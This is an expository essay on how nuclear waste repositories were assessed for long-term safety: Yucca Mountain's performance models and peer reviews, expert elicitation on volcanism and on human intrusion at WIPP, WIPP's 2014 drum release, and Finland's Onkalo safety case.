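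An average can be correct without resembling anything that would happen. About 1.25% of the fuel had no working cladding, so when the modellers assumed that one canister would fail early, they calculated a release of 1.25% of an average canister's contents. In reality the bare fuel would probably be concentrated in a few canisters. An early failure would then release nothing 98.75% of the time and 80 times the assumed amount the rest of the time.

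### The doses and the limits

The usual unit of dose in American rules is the millirem. An American receives about 300 millirem a year from natural sources.

In 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set dose limits for Yucca Mountain that applied for 10,000 years, although the largest projected doses came hundreds of thousands of years later. Congress had required the limits to be "based upon and consistent with" the findings of the National Academy of Sciences. In 1995 the Academy had found no scientific basis for stopping at 10,000 years and had judged that analysts could assess most of the geology for about a million. Nevada and several environmental groups sued, and in July 2004 the D.C. Circuit threw out the 10,000-year period because it did not meet Congress's requirement. The court did not decide for itself whether anyone can project a repository for a million years.

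The agency then added a second limit. EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) limits the dose to 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and 100 millirem a year from then until one million years. The table compares these limits with the department's projections of the highest dose, in millirem a year.

| Period | 1998 projection | 2008 projection | Limit since 2008 |
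|---|---|---|---|
| First 10,000 years | about 0.1 or less | 0.24 | 15 |
| 10,000 to 1 million years | roughly 200 to 300 | 2.0 | 100 |

No final dose limit existed in 1998. Under the later limits, the 1998 design would have passed easily for 10,000 years, after which its projected dose would have been two or three times the limit. By 2008 the projected long-term dose had fallen about a hundredfold, because engineers had moved the nickel alloy to the outside of the canister and put titanium shields above it, and modellers had revised their corrosion rates. The projected short-term dose rose slightly because the 2008 figure included earthquakes and volcanic eruptions, which the 1998 base case left out.

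### What the peer reviewers found in 1999

The department's contractor had asked six outside experts, including Robert Budnitz of the Lewis committee, to follow the 1998 assessment for two years as the Total System Performance Assessment Peer Review Panel. The panel's *Final Report* (1999) strongly criticizes the result, though it is polite about the modellers.

Congress had asked for the repository's "probable behavior". The reviewers thought the assessment was unlikely to describe this, and added that such a projection might be "beyond the analytical capabilities of any scientific and engineering team". The time periods were too long, the mountain was too varied, and nobody could model how heat, water, chemistry and rock movement all affected one another. The reviewers also faulted the project for not doing research that it could have done.

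They listed what a credible analysis would have needed: models that capture the important processes, adequate data, proper links between the models, and tests of the modelled behaviour. They found important gaps in all four. For example, more than half of the path that the groundwater would take to the valley, a stretch of 10 kilometres or more, had no boreholes. The dose model assumed that farmers had irrigated their fields with contaminated water for one year, although radioactive material could build up in the soil for centuries. Steel expands to two or three times its volume when it rusts, and no one had analysed whether rust from the outer layer would crush the alloy layer inside it.

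Other assumptions were too pessimistic. The modellers assumed that water would coat all the fuel as soon as a canister had its first hole, although the holes were likely to be small pits and tight cracks. The reviewers therefore could not say whether the projected dose was too high or too low. Lewis and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about Rasmussen's core-melt figure.

Corrosion of the canister mattered most, but the reviewers found opinion about it instead of the measurements they had hoped for. A canister is in danger when its surface is cool enough to be wet but still hot enough for corrosion to bore into crevices. At higher temperatures it stays dry and hardly corrodes, and at lower ones a thin film on the alloy protects it. The modellers put the dangerous band between 80°C and 100°C, so the damage depended on how long a canister took to cool through it. If the lower edge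 were actually 60°C, the band would be twice as wide, and the canister would spend more than twice as long in it, because waste cools more slowly as it ages.

Both temperatures and the acidity of the water on the metal came from expert elicitation. The peer reviewers thought the reasoning was sound, but a laboratory could have measured these quantities in reasonable time and at reasonable cost. They wrote that elicited opinion "should not be used as a first option" in such cases, and complained that the project had in several instances used elicitation as a quick and cheap way to generate "data".

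They did not object to how the project questioned its experts. The interviews followed a formal protocol, much as the second round of NUREG-1150 had. The experts also knew of studies that the staff had missed, and their criticism led the staff to replace a poor model of groundwater flow. But while a careful interview can draw out what experts know about an alloy, it can't establish the temperature at which the alloy fails if nobody has measured it.

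### Water that moved faster than the model

One part of the assessment, how water moves through the mountain, was tested. Early modellers had believed that very little water entered the rock and that it crept through the pores. The project then dug an eight-kilometre tunnel into the mountain, which let scientists check this by looking for chlorine-36.

Chlorine-36 is a rare radioactive form of chlorine. Nuclear tests in the 1950s and 1960s released large amounts of it into the atmosphere, and rain carried it to the ground. Rock that contains more chlorine-36 than occurs naturally has therefore been in contact with water from the last few decades. *Chlorine-36 data at Yucca Mountain* (2003) reports such elevated levels at several places in the tunnel. Some water had passed through the rock layer above the repository in 40 years or less, according to *Use of chlorine-36 and other geochemical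 data to test a groundwater flow*.

The 1998 modellers raised the maximum infiltration rate tenfold. The peer reviewers attributed the increase to field evidence gathered over several years, and noted that it was consistent with the chlorine-36 findings. With more water, more canisters would get wet and leaks would start earlier. The department responded by strengthening the canisters, and the project came to rely largely on them rather than on the dryness of the mountain, as it had at first.

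The chlorine results contradicted the old model. This was the most informative check in the whole programme, because nobody had tuned the model to those results and they could have supported it. But when the US Geological Survey drilled new boreholes to repeat the finding at one fault zone, it did not find the signal. A university team examined the conflict in *Bomb-Pulse Chlorine-36 at the Proposed Yucca Mountain Repository Horizon*. *Recent measurements of 36Cl in Yucca Mountain rock, soil and seepage* reported another set of samples, which suggested recent water at one fault and none at four other sites. Fast paths probably exist in a few places, but the evidence for them is weaker than it looked in 1998. The higher infiltration rate doesn't depend on them alone.

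Another assumption in the 1998 model was that almost no water would reach the tunnels while the rock was hot, but when researchers heated a large block of the same kind of rock, they saw water seep through it in bursts.

### How an important input came to look unimportant

Modellers use a *sensitivity analysis* to help a project with limited money decide what to study next. It ranks the inputs by how much of the variation in the dose each one explains. In the 1998 ranking, water seeping into the tunnels was near the top, while fuel cladding was not among the top inputs.

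The reviewers thought that this was an artefact, and a model with two inputs shows why. Let W be the yearly dose, in millirem, if all the cladding had failed. It depends on how much water gets in, and nobody knows it better than "somewhere from 1 to 100". Let F be the fraction of the cladding that has failed. Then

dose = W × F.

Suppose the modellers are confident about the cladding and let F run only from 1% to 2%. Moving W across its range changes the dose by a factor of 100, while doing the same with F changes it by a factor of 2. If the modellers admit that they don't know how the cladding will age, and let F run from 1% to 100%, the two inputs matter equally. In the table, each input is as likely to fall in one doubling of its range as in any other, and variation is measured on the same logarithmic scale.

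| Range for failed cladding | Variation due to water | Variation due to cladding | Highest possible dose | Chance of exceeding 15 millirem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 98% | 2% | 2 | none |
| 1% to 100% | 50% | 50% | 100 | 8% |

The metal is the same in both rows. With the narrow range, a manager would read that cladding explains 2% of the variation and spend nothing on testing it, so nobody would find out that the range was too narrow. The same error can distort a reactor study's ranking of weak points.

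Something close to this happened in 1998. The modellers wrote that the cladding was not a top input because its range was not very wide. Yet in another of their calculations, removing the cladding raised the dose at 10,000 years nearly a hundredfold. The peer reviewers found too little evidence about how irradiated cladding corrodes in repository conditions, and they knew of no other country's programme that relied on it. The 2008 assessment instead assumed that the cladding on commercial fuel gave no protection from the start.

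### Ten volcanologists

Small volcanoes have erupted near Yucca Mountain within the last few million years. If another eruption sent a *dike*, a sheet of rising magma, through the tunnels, it could break open canisters. Laboratory experiments could not have shown how likely this was, so the department had a much better reason to ask experts in this case.

*Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (1996) drew on ten experts and gives each one's results by name. The experts judged which past eruptions to count, how many others might lie hidden under sediment, and whether new ones would stay in the neighbouring valley, Crater Flat. The analysts used each expert's judgments to calculate the yearly chance that a dike would cut through the repository.

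Wendell Duffield's average was the lowest, at 1.6 in a billion per year. He put most weight on the recent past and expected eruptions to stay in Crater Flat. George Thompson's was the highest, at 33 in a billion. The analysts gave all ten experts equal weight and got an average of 15 in a billion, or about one in 67 million, with a 90% range from 0.54 to 49 in a billion. Only about a third of the total variance came from differences between experts, and the rest came from the uncertainty each expert expressed about their own answers.

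The choice of experts still mattered, because the rules required the department to model any event with a yearly chance of at least 10 in a billion. Four of the ten experts' average estimates were below that threshold. If the whole panel had given estimates like those four, the department could have left eruptions out. Instead, the modellers had to include them, and in the 2008 assessment magma and earthquakes accounted for most of the projected dose.

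To test whether a different panel would have given a different answer, the analysts simulated 1,000 panels, each made by drawing ten names at random from the original ten, with repeats allowed. The results barely varied, and they concluded that repeating the whole study would give a similar answer. But every simulated panel contained only people from the real one, who had all seen the same data.

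An aerial survey in 1999 picked up magnetic signals that might be from as many as a dozen buried volcanoes. The department drilled into some of these sites and held a second elicitation, and *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation of the probability* (2008) reports the results. Most of the buried lava turned out to be more than five million years old. The central estimate held up well, with a slightly higher average and a slightly lower median. But the upper end of the 90% range doubled, so the range now ran from about 0.6 to 100 in a billion. The experts were less certain after ten more years of research, which suggests that the first range was too narrow.

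The mountain itself offers a rough check on the high end. Some geologists outside the panel had argued for a yearly chance as high as one in a million. The rock at Yucca Mountain is more than 10 million years old, so at that rate about ten dikes should have cut through the site by now. Nobody has found any there. If dikes arrived at random and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none would be

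e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00005,

or about 1 in 20,000. At the panel's rate the expected number is 0.15, so finding none is no surprise. It would be no surprise at a rate a hundred times lower either, so this check can rule out frequent dikes but can't tell rare ones from very rare ones.

Little of this doubt reached the public. A fact sheet from the Yucca Mountain Project put the chance that the repository would go undisturbed in a given year at about "99.9999984 percent". Written the same way, the two ends of the 1996 range are 99.9999951% and 99.999999946%. The risk at one end is 90 times the risk at the other, but a reader would hardly notice the difference in this form. Over a million years, the average estimate implies about a 1.5% chance that a dike hits the repository.

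### Can anyone validate such a model?

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argued in *Burying Uncertainty* (1993) that the project's scientists based their confidence on bad inferences. They studied rock and metal for a few years and extrapolated to thousands. They relied on models that they could not check against a real repository, and they tended to treat not knowing how the repository could fail as evidence that it was safe. She pointed to Maxey Flats, a waste site in Kentucky, where experts had predicted that plutonium would move half an inch in 24,000 years, but it was found two miles away within about ten years. Some of it may have travelled over the ground rather than through it, in which case the experts had failed to account for an important route.

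Her complaint about short studies applies to the 2008 assessment too. By then the project had replaced much of the opinion about corrosion with experiments, as the reviewers wanted. But the longest of the tests behind its corrosion rates had run for about five years, and the model applied those rates for up to a million years. This extrapolation may be defensible if chemists understand why the metal corrodes slowly and know that the reason will persist. Confidence in the repository's safety depends on that understanding, because the measurements cover almost none of the period.

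In a 1994 article in *Science*, Shrader-Frechette joined the historian of science Naomi Oreskes and the hydrologist Kenneth Belitz in arguing more generally that nobody can verify a model of a natural system. Verifying something means showing that it is true, which people can do only in closed systems such as arithmetic, where they know everything that bears on the answer. A mountain is an open system, and there will always be a crack or a chemical reaction that the modellers don't know about.

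A model can correctly predict the water levels in wells and still be wrong. Two errors may have cancelled, or a quite different model may fit the observations equally well. Oreskes and colleagues accepted that observations can partly confirm a model, and that more varied observations confirm it better. They thought models were most useful for challenging what scientists already believe.

The 1998 assessment shows that a model can fit measurements without the fit confirming much. After the modellers raised the infiltration rate, their model no longer fitted the measurements. They restored the fit by reducing the exchange of water in the model between fractures and the surrounding rock, by as much as a factor of 10,000. The peer reviewers found no convincing physical meaning in this factor. The modellers were also estimating more than 150 quantities from fewer than 300 pieces of data, which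 gave them a lot of freedom to make the model fit. The chlorine-36 results were a stronger test because nobody had adjusted the model to fit them beforehand.

Modellers reply that critics have mistaken the purpose of a performance assessment. Rechard and colleagues say that it estimates risk and does not make a precise prediction. Predicting a thunderstorm means giving the day and the place, but estimating the risk of storms requires knowing only how severe they get and how often they occur. Storm risk can be estimated from records, whereas repository modellers have to create a "synthetic record" by running the model many times. The EPA requires only a "reasonable expectation" that doses will stay below the limits, and it warned in an earlier rule for waste repositories that proof "is not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word".

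That is a good answer to anyone who wants to know which canister will leak in which century. It also partly answers the criticism in the 1999 review, since probable behaviour is harder to establish than compliance with a limit. But a range is still a claim that the truth probably lies inside it. That claim can be wrong, as the cladding shows, because a synthetic record contains only what the modellers put into it.

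The reviewers suggested making pessimistic assumptions where realistic ones were out of reach. If nobody can calculate which canisters will get wet, analysts can assume that they all will. If the dose still stays below the limit, the safety argument no longer depends on the seepage model. Dropping credit for the cladding in 2008 was a similar step. But too many pessimistic assumptions can make a safe design look unsafe, and in a complicated system it is not always clear which assumption is the pessimistic one. A hotter repository, for example, keeps its canisters dry for longer but also changes the surrounding rock and water more.

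At the department's request, ten international specialists spent about four months of 2001 reviewing the successor to the 1998 assessment, and they reached a more favorable verdict than the 1999 reviewers had. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *An International Peer Review of the Yucca Mountain Project TSPA-SR* calls the assessment's method sound and an adequate basis for saying that the repository would probably comply for 10,000 years. The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because the specialists were answering an easier question about a newer design, and they looked mainly at the overall method and left the detail of the separate models to others.

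The specialists trusted the results less beyond 10,000 years, because the modellers had left out processes that seemed unimportant before then. Spot checks also turned up two potentially important processes that were missing from the list. The specialists thought the American rules had encouraged the project to put showing that its numbers met a limit ahead of explaining how the repository would keep the waste in.

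Their main technical worry was *risk dilution*. Suppose the repository is certain to expose its neighbours to 500 millirem a year for 1,000 years, five times the long-term limit, but nobody knows when. If those 1,000 years could fall anywhere within a 100,000-year period, only one model run in a hundred shows the exposure in any given year, so the average dose is 5 millirem. If they could fall anywhere within a million years, the average is 0.5 millirem. Every run exceeds the limit at some point, but the average stays far below it, so greater uncertainty about the timing makes the repository look safer.

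## The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant: experts on future societies, and an accident in year fifteen

Yucca Mountain's modellers mostly had to predict what rock, water and metal would do, but at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), the only deep repository the United States has opened, the main long-term danger is that someone will drill into it.

WIPP lies 26 miles east of Carlsbad, New Mexico, in a bed of salt about 650 metres down. Since 1999 the Department of Energy has buried waste from nuclear weapons production there, such as gloves, clothing and laboratory equipment contaminated with plutonium. The salt suits the job well because it has been stable for about 250 million years, little water moves through it, and it slowly flows and closes any cracks. In early calculations, nothing escaped from an undisturbed repository for 50,000 years.

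But the region is also rich in potash, oil and gas. If people forget what lies under the site, a crew looking for oil might drill through the waste and leave a path to the surface. The rock below the salt holds scattered pockets of pressurized brine, and a hole that reached one could let the brine into the repository. The department had to consider such accidents over the next 10,000 years. Geologists could tell it how salt behaves over that time, but it also needed someone to predict how people would behave.

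### Sixteen people picture the next 10,000 years

Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth (1991), in *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant*, describe how Sandia National Laboratories, which assessed WIPP's safety for the department, tried to find out. In 1990 Sandia wrote to 71 people at professional societies, government agencies, public interest groups and elsewhere, and received 126 nominations. Seventy nominees applied in time. Three professors (an oceanographer, a geologist and a decision analyst) chose sixteen of them and grouped them into four teams of four, partly by where they lived. The decision analyst, Hora, also helped question the teams and wrote up the results.

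The experts toured the site and practised stating their beliefs as probabilities. They then went home for two months, during which each was asked to do about two weeks of work, and came back for questioning. The procedure was modelled on NUREG-1150's second round, but the reactor experts in that study had estimated fairly well-defined quantities, such as the pressure in a building, while the WIPP teams first had to work out what the questions were.

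The Boston team wrote that "no expertise or methods of analysis exist" for forecasting future societies with any confidence. The Southwest team included Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer. In *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, Benford, Kirkwood and colleagues wrote that they were probably no better at the task than the first farmers of Mesopotamia would have been at predicting the modern world.

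Each team split the problem in its own way.

The Boston team started from six ways of disturbing the waste and worked back to the societies that might do it. Much depended on what people would remember. The team judged archaeologists 50 times more likely to dig if WIPP survived as a myth than if everyone had forgotten it. The four members disagreed widely on the chance that a technically advanced society would still know exactly what WIPP was after 3,000 to 10,000 years, giving estimates of 85%, 0%, 20% and 20%. The analysis used the average, 31%, which was at least 11 percentage points from every member's estimate.

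The Southwest team drew an event tree that branched first on whether the United States would keep control of the area, then on whether technical knowledge would rise, decline, or collapse and recover, and then on whether anyone would break in. The team put the chance of continued U.S. control at one in 1,000. It worried most about collapse and recovery, because people might relearn how to drill before they relearned what radioactivity was.

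Washington A based its future scenarios on demand for resources: growth as usual, a much faster scramble for minerals, a breakdown caused by war or political upheaval, and a steady state with extensive recycling.

Washington B multiplied its way from prices to boreholes. It gave resource prices a 70% chance of rising in the first 200 years, and drilling in the area a 40% chance if they rose and 20% if they did not. Drillers could reach the waste only if the government had stopped guarding it effectively, which the team thought 20% likely. That gives

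(0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2) × 0.2 = 0.068,

or about a 7% chance of drilling over the site in those 200 years.

Almost none of these inputs came from observation. The best exception was Gnome, a nuclear test site about six miles from WIPP, where the government had set off a nuclear device in the salt and left intense, long-lived radioactivity 1,250 feet down. Benford and colleagues found that less than thirty years later the site had a single marker, which was weathering and had been moved from its original place. It gave more information about the test than about the danger. One neglected site is thin evidence about 10,000 years, but it weakens the case for expecting people to guard a site carefully for centuries.

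The table gives the chances of at least one intrusion, which Hora and colleagues calculated for their conclusions. "Near future" means the first few centuries, though each team defined the period slightly differently.

| Team | Activity | Near future | Whole 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Drilling for oil and gas | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Boston | Wells for injecting other waste (three experts) | 0.3% or less | 1%, 29% and 82% |
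| Boston | Archaeology | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| Boston | Reopening WIPP to add waste | 42% | 49% |
| Boston | Underground explosions | 0.7% | 9.7% |
| Boston | Dams | 10% | 99% |
| Southwest | Mining | 0% | 0.9% |
| Southwest | Drilling and excavation | 1.0% | 6.9% |
| Washington A | Finding and extracting resources | 8.9% | 20% |
| Washington A | Mining machines, tunnels | 14% | 16% |
| Washington A | Indirect disturbance | 0.01% | 3.1% |
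| Washington B | Drilling for oil and gas | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Washington B | Water wells | 0.003% | 0.08% |
| Washington B | Archaeology and science | 0% | 3.0% |
| Washington B | Weather modification | 1.8% | 9.5% |

Some of the largest estimates matter least because they are for dams or extra rain, which Hora and colleagues did not expect to release any waste, or for reopening the repository, which could not happen by accident. For drilling and similar searches for resources, the teams' estimates range from 1% to 20%. Hora and colleagues refused to average them because the teams had defined the intrusions differently.

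The row for injection wells is the strangest. The Boston team ran out of time for this question, so Sandia wrote to the members asking for their rates. Three replied, without giving reasons, and their answers imply chances of 1%, 29% and 82%. Hora and colleagues admitted they had less than full confidence in these answers. The rest of the table looks more orderly, but it is hard to tell how much of that order comes from knowledge and how much from four people meeting until they produced a number.

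The executive summary also appears to contain an error. It gives the Washington B team's expected number of boreholes per square mile as 0.93, but the team's own inputs lead to about 0.23. They would lead to 0.93 only if the chance that the government stops guarding the site were 80%, and the team had put it at 20%. The table in the conclusions seems to be based on the lower figure. This is a small example of the calculation errors that Ord and colleagues warned about, and someone who read only the summary could not have caught it.

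### Checking the experts against themselves

The analysts could not compare these forecasts with real outcomes, so they compared some of them with one another. They asked the members of two teams for an intuitive estimate of the overall chance of accidental intrusion. Then they asked for the component probabilities and computed the overall chance from those.

For example, one member of the Southwest team gave rising knowledge a 50% chance, decline 10%, and collapse and recovery 40%. He put the chance of intrusion at 1% in the first case and 5% in each of the others. That comes to

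(0.5 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 0.05) + (0.4 × 0.05) = 0.03.

His intuitive answer had been 5%. The table shows all eight people.

| Expert | Intuitive median | Computed from parts |
|---|---|---|
| Southwest A | 5% | 3% |
| Southwest B | 8.5% | 4.6% |
| Southwest C | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Southwest D | 20% | 22% |
| Washington A, member A | 30–50% | 37% |
| Washington A, member B | almost 50% | 37% |
| Washington A, member C | 30% | 40% |
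| Washington A, member D | 7% | 70% |

The expert in the last row gave two answers that differ by a factor of ten because he had answered two different questions. His 7% allowed for guards and fences, which he thought could last for many centuries, but when he estimated the parts, he assumed there were none. The check was useful because an analyst with only one of the numbers would have misunderstood him.

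The agreement in the other seven rows is less reassuring than it looks. The Southwest members had already drawn their tree and calculated with it before anyone asked for their intuition, and Hora and colleagues thought this might explain the agreement. Washington A's tree took shape only during the questioning, so the agreement of its first three members is slightly better evidence that their answers reflected what they believed.

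A sincere estimate can still be wrong. A gambler who is convinced that a fair coin lands heads nine times in ten will guess that two tosses give two heads about 81% of the time. He will also get 81% if he multiplies his own figures, but the real chance is 25%. Comparing his guess with his calculation cannot expose the mistake, because both come from the same false belief.

The check also can't show which experts' estimates are better, since both teams were fairly coherent but their estimates differed by a factor of about five. The Southwest team's averaged parts give an 8% chance of intrusion over 10,000 years. The parts from Washington A's first three members give about 23% in the first 200 years and 17% after that, or roughly 41% in all.

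Hora and colleagues seem to have known this. They most valued the qualitative results, such as the list of ways people might intrude into the repository and the warning that no government was likely to monitor the site for long. Two of the teams also suggested considering no marker, since a monument might attract curious people.

### A century of drilling, repeated a hundred times

The drilling rate that counted for WIPP's certification came from a different method. Under a 1996 rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, the department must count the deep boreholes that people have drilled in the surrounding Delaware Basin over the past 100 years. It must then assume that drilling goes on at random places and times for the whole period. In 1996 there were 10,804 deep holes in 23,102 square kilometres, which gives

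(10,804 / 23,102) × (10,000 / 100) = 46.8 holes per square kilometre.

The department assumed somewhat less drilling for the first 700 years, as the EPA (1998) noted in its review.

Tracy (2019), in *Feasibility and Risks of Human Intrusion in WIPP*, a briefing for the National Academies, reports that the rule implied about five boreholes through the repository in 10,000 years. If drilling is random, the chance that no borehole hits the repository is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, so under the rule someone would almost certainly hit the waste. The four teams had put the chance of intrusion by drilling and similar activities at between 1% and 20%.

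Most of the gap comes from a disagreement about how long people will drill for oil and gas. The Boston team, like Washington B, thought drilling would end within 300 to 500 years. It expected 0.86 holes per square mile, or about 0.33 per square kilometre, which is 140 times fewer than the rule produced. The team's view is surely more realistic than assuming that the oil industry will last until the year 12000. But the rule's number can still be useful, like the pessimistic assumptions that the Yucca Mountain reviewers recommended. It also comes from a count of boreholes, which anyone can check, unlike the Boston team's view of future oil prices.

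However, the count has changed. The figures below are from the Department of Energy's *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Delaware Basin Monitoring Annual Report* (2024). The last column scales up the original five hits in proportion.

| Year | Deep boreholes counted | Holes per km² in 10,000 years | Expected hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 10,804 | 46.8 | 5 |
| 2004 | 12,531 | 54.2 | 6 |
| 2012 | 15,558 | 67.3 | 7 |
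| 2019 | 24,408 | 105.7 | 11 |
| 2023 | 33,737 | 141.6 | 15 |

In his briefing, Tracy used a drilling rate of 67.3 and remarked that a change of about 40% within two decades made for a poor 10,000-year projection. By 2023 the rate had tripled, and it would have been 146 without a recent change in the formula. In the 1980s, before there was a rule based on counting holes, the EPA had suggested that analysts of such sites need not assume more than 30 holes per square kilometre.

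The rate will probably go on rising even if the drillers slow down. There was hardly any drilling in the region before 1960, so each year the 100-year window drops a nearly empty year from its far end and gains a busy one. The Department of Energy expects this to continue for many years. About 17,100 holes were added to the count between 2013 and 2023. A whole century at that pace would bring the rate to

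(17,100 / 23,102) × (10,000 / 10) ≈ 740 holes per square kilometre,

or roughly 80 hits. Tracy (2025), in *Sociotechnical risks posed by the geologic disposal of weapons plutonium*, makes a similar comparison and finds that a ten-year average would give 15 times the 1996 rate. He does not claim that ten years is the right window. His point is that drilling comes in booms, so the answer depends mostly on where the window happens to fall.

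The rules also hold technology constant. Analysts must assume that crews will drill and seal their holes for 10,000 years as they do now. In 1996 the department reported that drillers in the basin seldom drilled horizontally, because it cost too much. Less than thirty years later, in the year to August 2023, all 29 wells completed near WIPP had a horizontal section, typically about two miles long. One well can now drain oil from rock that used to need several, so even a correct count of holes means something different from what it meant in 1996.

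Department staff have argued that none of this matters, because even with more boreholes they still find "a continuing large margin in terms of demonstrating regulatory compliance". Some evidence supports them. In the 1990s the department put the chance that a borehole would strike pressurised brine at 8%. The EPA made it rerun the calculation with values from 1% to 60%, and the results barely changed.

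Part of that margin comes from chemistry. Workers place large sacks of magnesium oxide on top of the drums. If water gets in, the powder should absorb the carbon dioxide given off by microbes and so keep plutonium from dissolving easily. In 2000 the National Research Council questioned whether the sacks were worth having, because their chemical performance was so uncertain. Tracy said in 2019 that nobody had specifically studied how the powder behaves with brine, plutonium and carbon dioxide together. Uncertainty about drillers has thus been partly replaced by uncertainty about the powder, which is an improvement because chemists can test the powder.

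### Drum 68660

On the night of February 14, 2014, just under fifteen years after the first shipment, a drum burst in one of WIPP's underground rooms. Nobody was below ground. An air monitor triggered an alarm and the ventilation system switched to filters, but a small amount of plutonium and americium escaped to the surface. Tests later found traces of radioactive material in 22 workers, all at low doses.

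The drum, number 68660, came from Los Alamos National Laboratory. It held nitrate salts left over from plutonium work. The salts contained liquid, so they had to be mixed with an absorbent. Nitrates supply oxygen, which makes them dangerous next to anything that burns, so a mineral absorbent would have been the safe choice. According to Tracy, a notetaker at a meeting about the packing instructions heard "inorganic" as "an organic". The revised instructions called for organic material, and workers packed the salts with wheat-based cat litter. The mixture slowly heated up until the drum broke open.

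The mistake was small, and several people could have caught it. The department's investigators found "no evidence that any type of technical evaluation occurred" to check whether the absorbent suited the waste. They also reported that managers had not welcomed questioning attitudes. Because the error was in the instructions, workers packed hundreds of other drums the same way, which reactor engineers would recognise as a common-cause failure.

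WIPP accepted no waste for almost three years. The department first estimated that recovery would cost about $240 million, not counting new ventilation. In 2016 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the long-term cost could exceed $2 billion. The site has since resumed regular work. It received 432 shipments in fiscal 2025, according to Barber (2025) in *DOE, contractor managers update WIPP progress during forum*.

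The safety analysis for daily operations failed to prevent the accident because it relied heavily on WIPP's acceptance rules, which barred incompatible chemicals. Staff at WIPP do not open the drums, so they depended on the sender to follow the rules. If the paperwork was accurate, a drum was very unlikely to heat itself until it burst. Any small probability that an analyst gave to such an event was therefore P(X | A), in the notation of Ord and colleagues, where A included the assumption that nobody at Los Alamos had mixed wheat with the nitrates.

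Defenders of the long-term assessment can fairly say that the accident did not undermine it. That assessment starts when the repository closes and concerns boreholes, brine and slowly flowing salt. A drum that bursts in an open, ventilated room is no evidence about any of them. The accident is even less relevant to the work of the 1990 teams, who were told to begin after closure and a century of guarding. They imagined robot miners, dams and a breakaway Free State of Chihuahua, but nobody had asked them about a packing room in Los Alamos. In the Department of Energy's *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Year in Review* for 2024, officials went further and marked the site's anniversary as "25 years of safe and successful operation".

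The other reading is that a long-term assessment also depends on what is in the drums, because their contents affect how much gas forms and how easily plutonium dissolves. In 2014, hundreds of drums turned out not to contain what the rules required. Tracy compares the magnesium oxide to the absorbent that caused the accident. Los Alamos had added the absorbent to make the waste safer, and the sacks of magnesium oxide are also there for safety, in a mixture that is harder to study.

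This parallel shows only that such a thing can happen. Magnesium oxide has had far more scrutiny than the cat litter, which had none, and it does not burn. The point about the drums' contents is stronger. The accident is modest evidence against an assumption that underlies both the long-term models and the operational analysis, that the people packing the waste do what the documents say. The experts gave that assumption much less attention than they gave to drillers in the distant future, although they could have checked it by opening a few drums.

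It may matter more in future. When Tracy wrote his article, the department planned to bury 34 tonnes of surplus weapons plutonium at WIPP, which would bring the total to nearly four times what the repository was designed for. Workers would first dilute the plutonium with a material that the department calls inert. Its composition is classified, so outside chemists cannot check that claim.

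## Onkalo: how a repository safety case won a licence

The main protective material at Onkalo, Finland's repository for spent nuclear fuel, is copper. Outside chemists have had ample opportunity to examine it, and some have argued for years that it will fail. The Finnish government still granted the repository an operating licence on October 22, 2026. According to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026), it was the first spent fuel repository in the world to receive one.

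Onkalo lies under Olkiluoto, an island on Finland's west coast. Posiva, owned by two Finnish power producers, plans to bury up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium there in about 3,300 canisters. eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026) gives Posiva's estimate that the fuel will take about 100,000 years to become no more radioactive than uranium ore. The safety case therefore has to cover a period ten times as long as the one the WIPP teams considered.

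### Four barriers

Posiva and the Swedish waste company SKB developed the design, called KBS-3, over several decades. SKB plans to use it too, at Forsmark in Sweden. Finland's Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority, STUK (2015), describes the barriers in its review of Posiva's construction plans. From the inside out, they are:

1. **The canister.** A cast-iron insert holds the fuel and gives the canister its strength. A copper shell around it resists corrosion. In the Swedish version the copper is 50 mm thick, according to Hicks (2015), in *Quality Assurance in SKB's Copper Corrosion Experiments*.
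2. **The buffer.** Each canister stands in its own hole, packed in bentonite, a clay that swells when it gets wet. Water can hardly flow through swollen bentonite, so corrosive chemicals can reach the copper only by slow diffusion. Nuclear News' *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland's Onkalo repository* (2026) reports that Posiva drilled the first hole for a real canister in August 2026. It is 8.4 metres deep and 1.75 metres wide.
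3. **The backfill.** More swelling clay fills the tunnel above the holes, and a concrete plug closes it.
4. **The bedrock.** About 430 metres of rock, 1.9 billion years old, separate the fuel from the surface. Posiva chooses sections with few fractures, where little water moves.

The barriers are meant to keep the radioactive material inside the canisters and to slow whatever escapes if a canister fails. But they are not independent, so their failure probabilities cannot simply be multiplied together. The clay protects the copper properly only after it has swollen, and it swells only if the rock lets in enough water. Much of the dispute over copper is about what happens before the clay has swollen.

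### Scenarios and doses

Posiva built its safety case around scenarios that describe how the repository might develop. In the base scenario, one or a few canisters have a manufacturing defect and everything else works as planned. Variant scenarios add smaller deviations, and disturbance scenarios cover unlikely events such as earthquakes and drilling. For each scenario, Posiva calculated how much radioactive material would escape and where it would go.

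Finnish rules limit the yearly dose to the most exposed people to 0.1 millisievert (10 millirem), somewhat less than the 15 millirem allowed at Yucca Mountain. This limit applies for at least several thousand years, and Posiva calculated doses for the first 10,000. The analysts could assume that people's habits and diet would not change. For later periods the rules drop doses, which depend on how people live, and limit the amount of each radioactive substance that reaches the surface environment. If r is the release of a substance and L its limit, then

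r₁/L₁ + r₂/L₂ + r₃/L₃ + … < 1.

Two substances at 40% of their limits would pass, and three would not. The table gives the main results from the 2015 review.

| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Base and variant scenarios | releases about 10,000 times below the limit |
| Barriers perform worse than planned | about 1,000 times below |
| Rock movement breaks a canister after 40,000 or 155,000 years | about 10 times below |
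| The iron insert corrodes rapidly, and its resistance is gone after 15,000 years | about 10 times below |
| Rock movement breaks a canister after 200 years | about 3 millisieverts a year, 30 times the dose limit |

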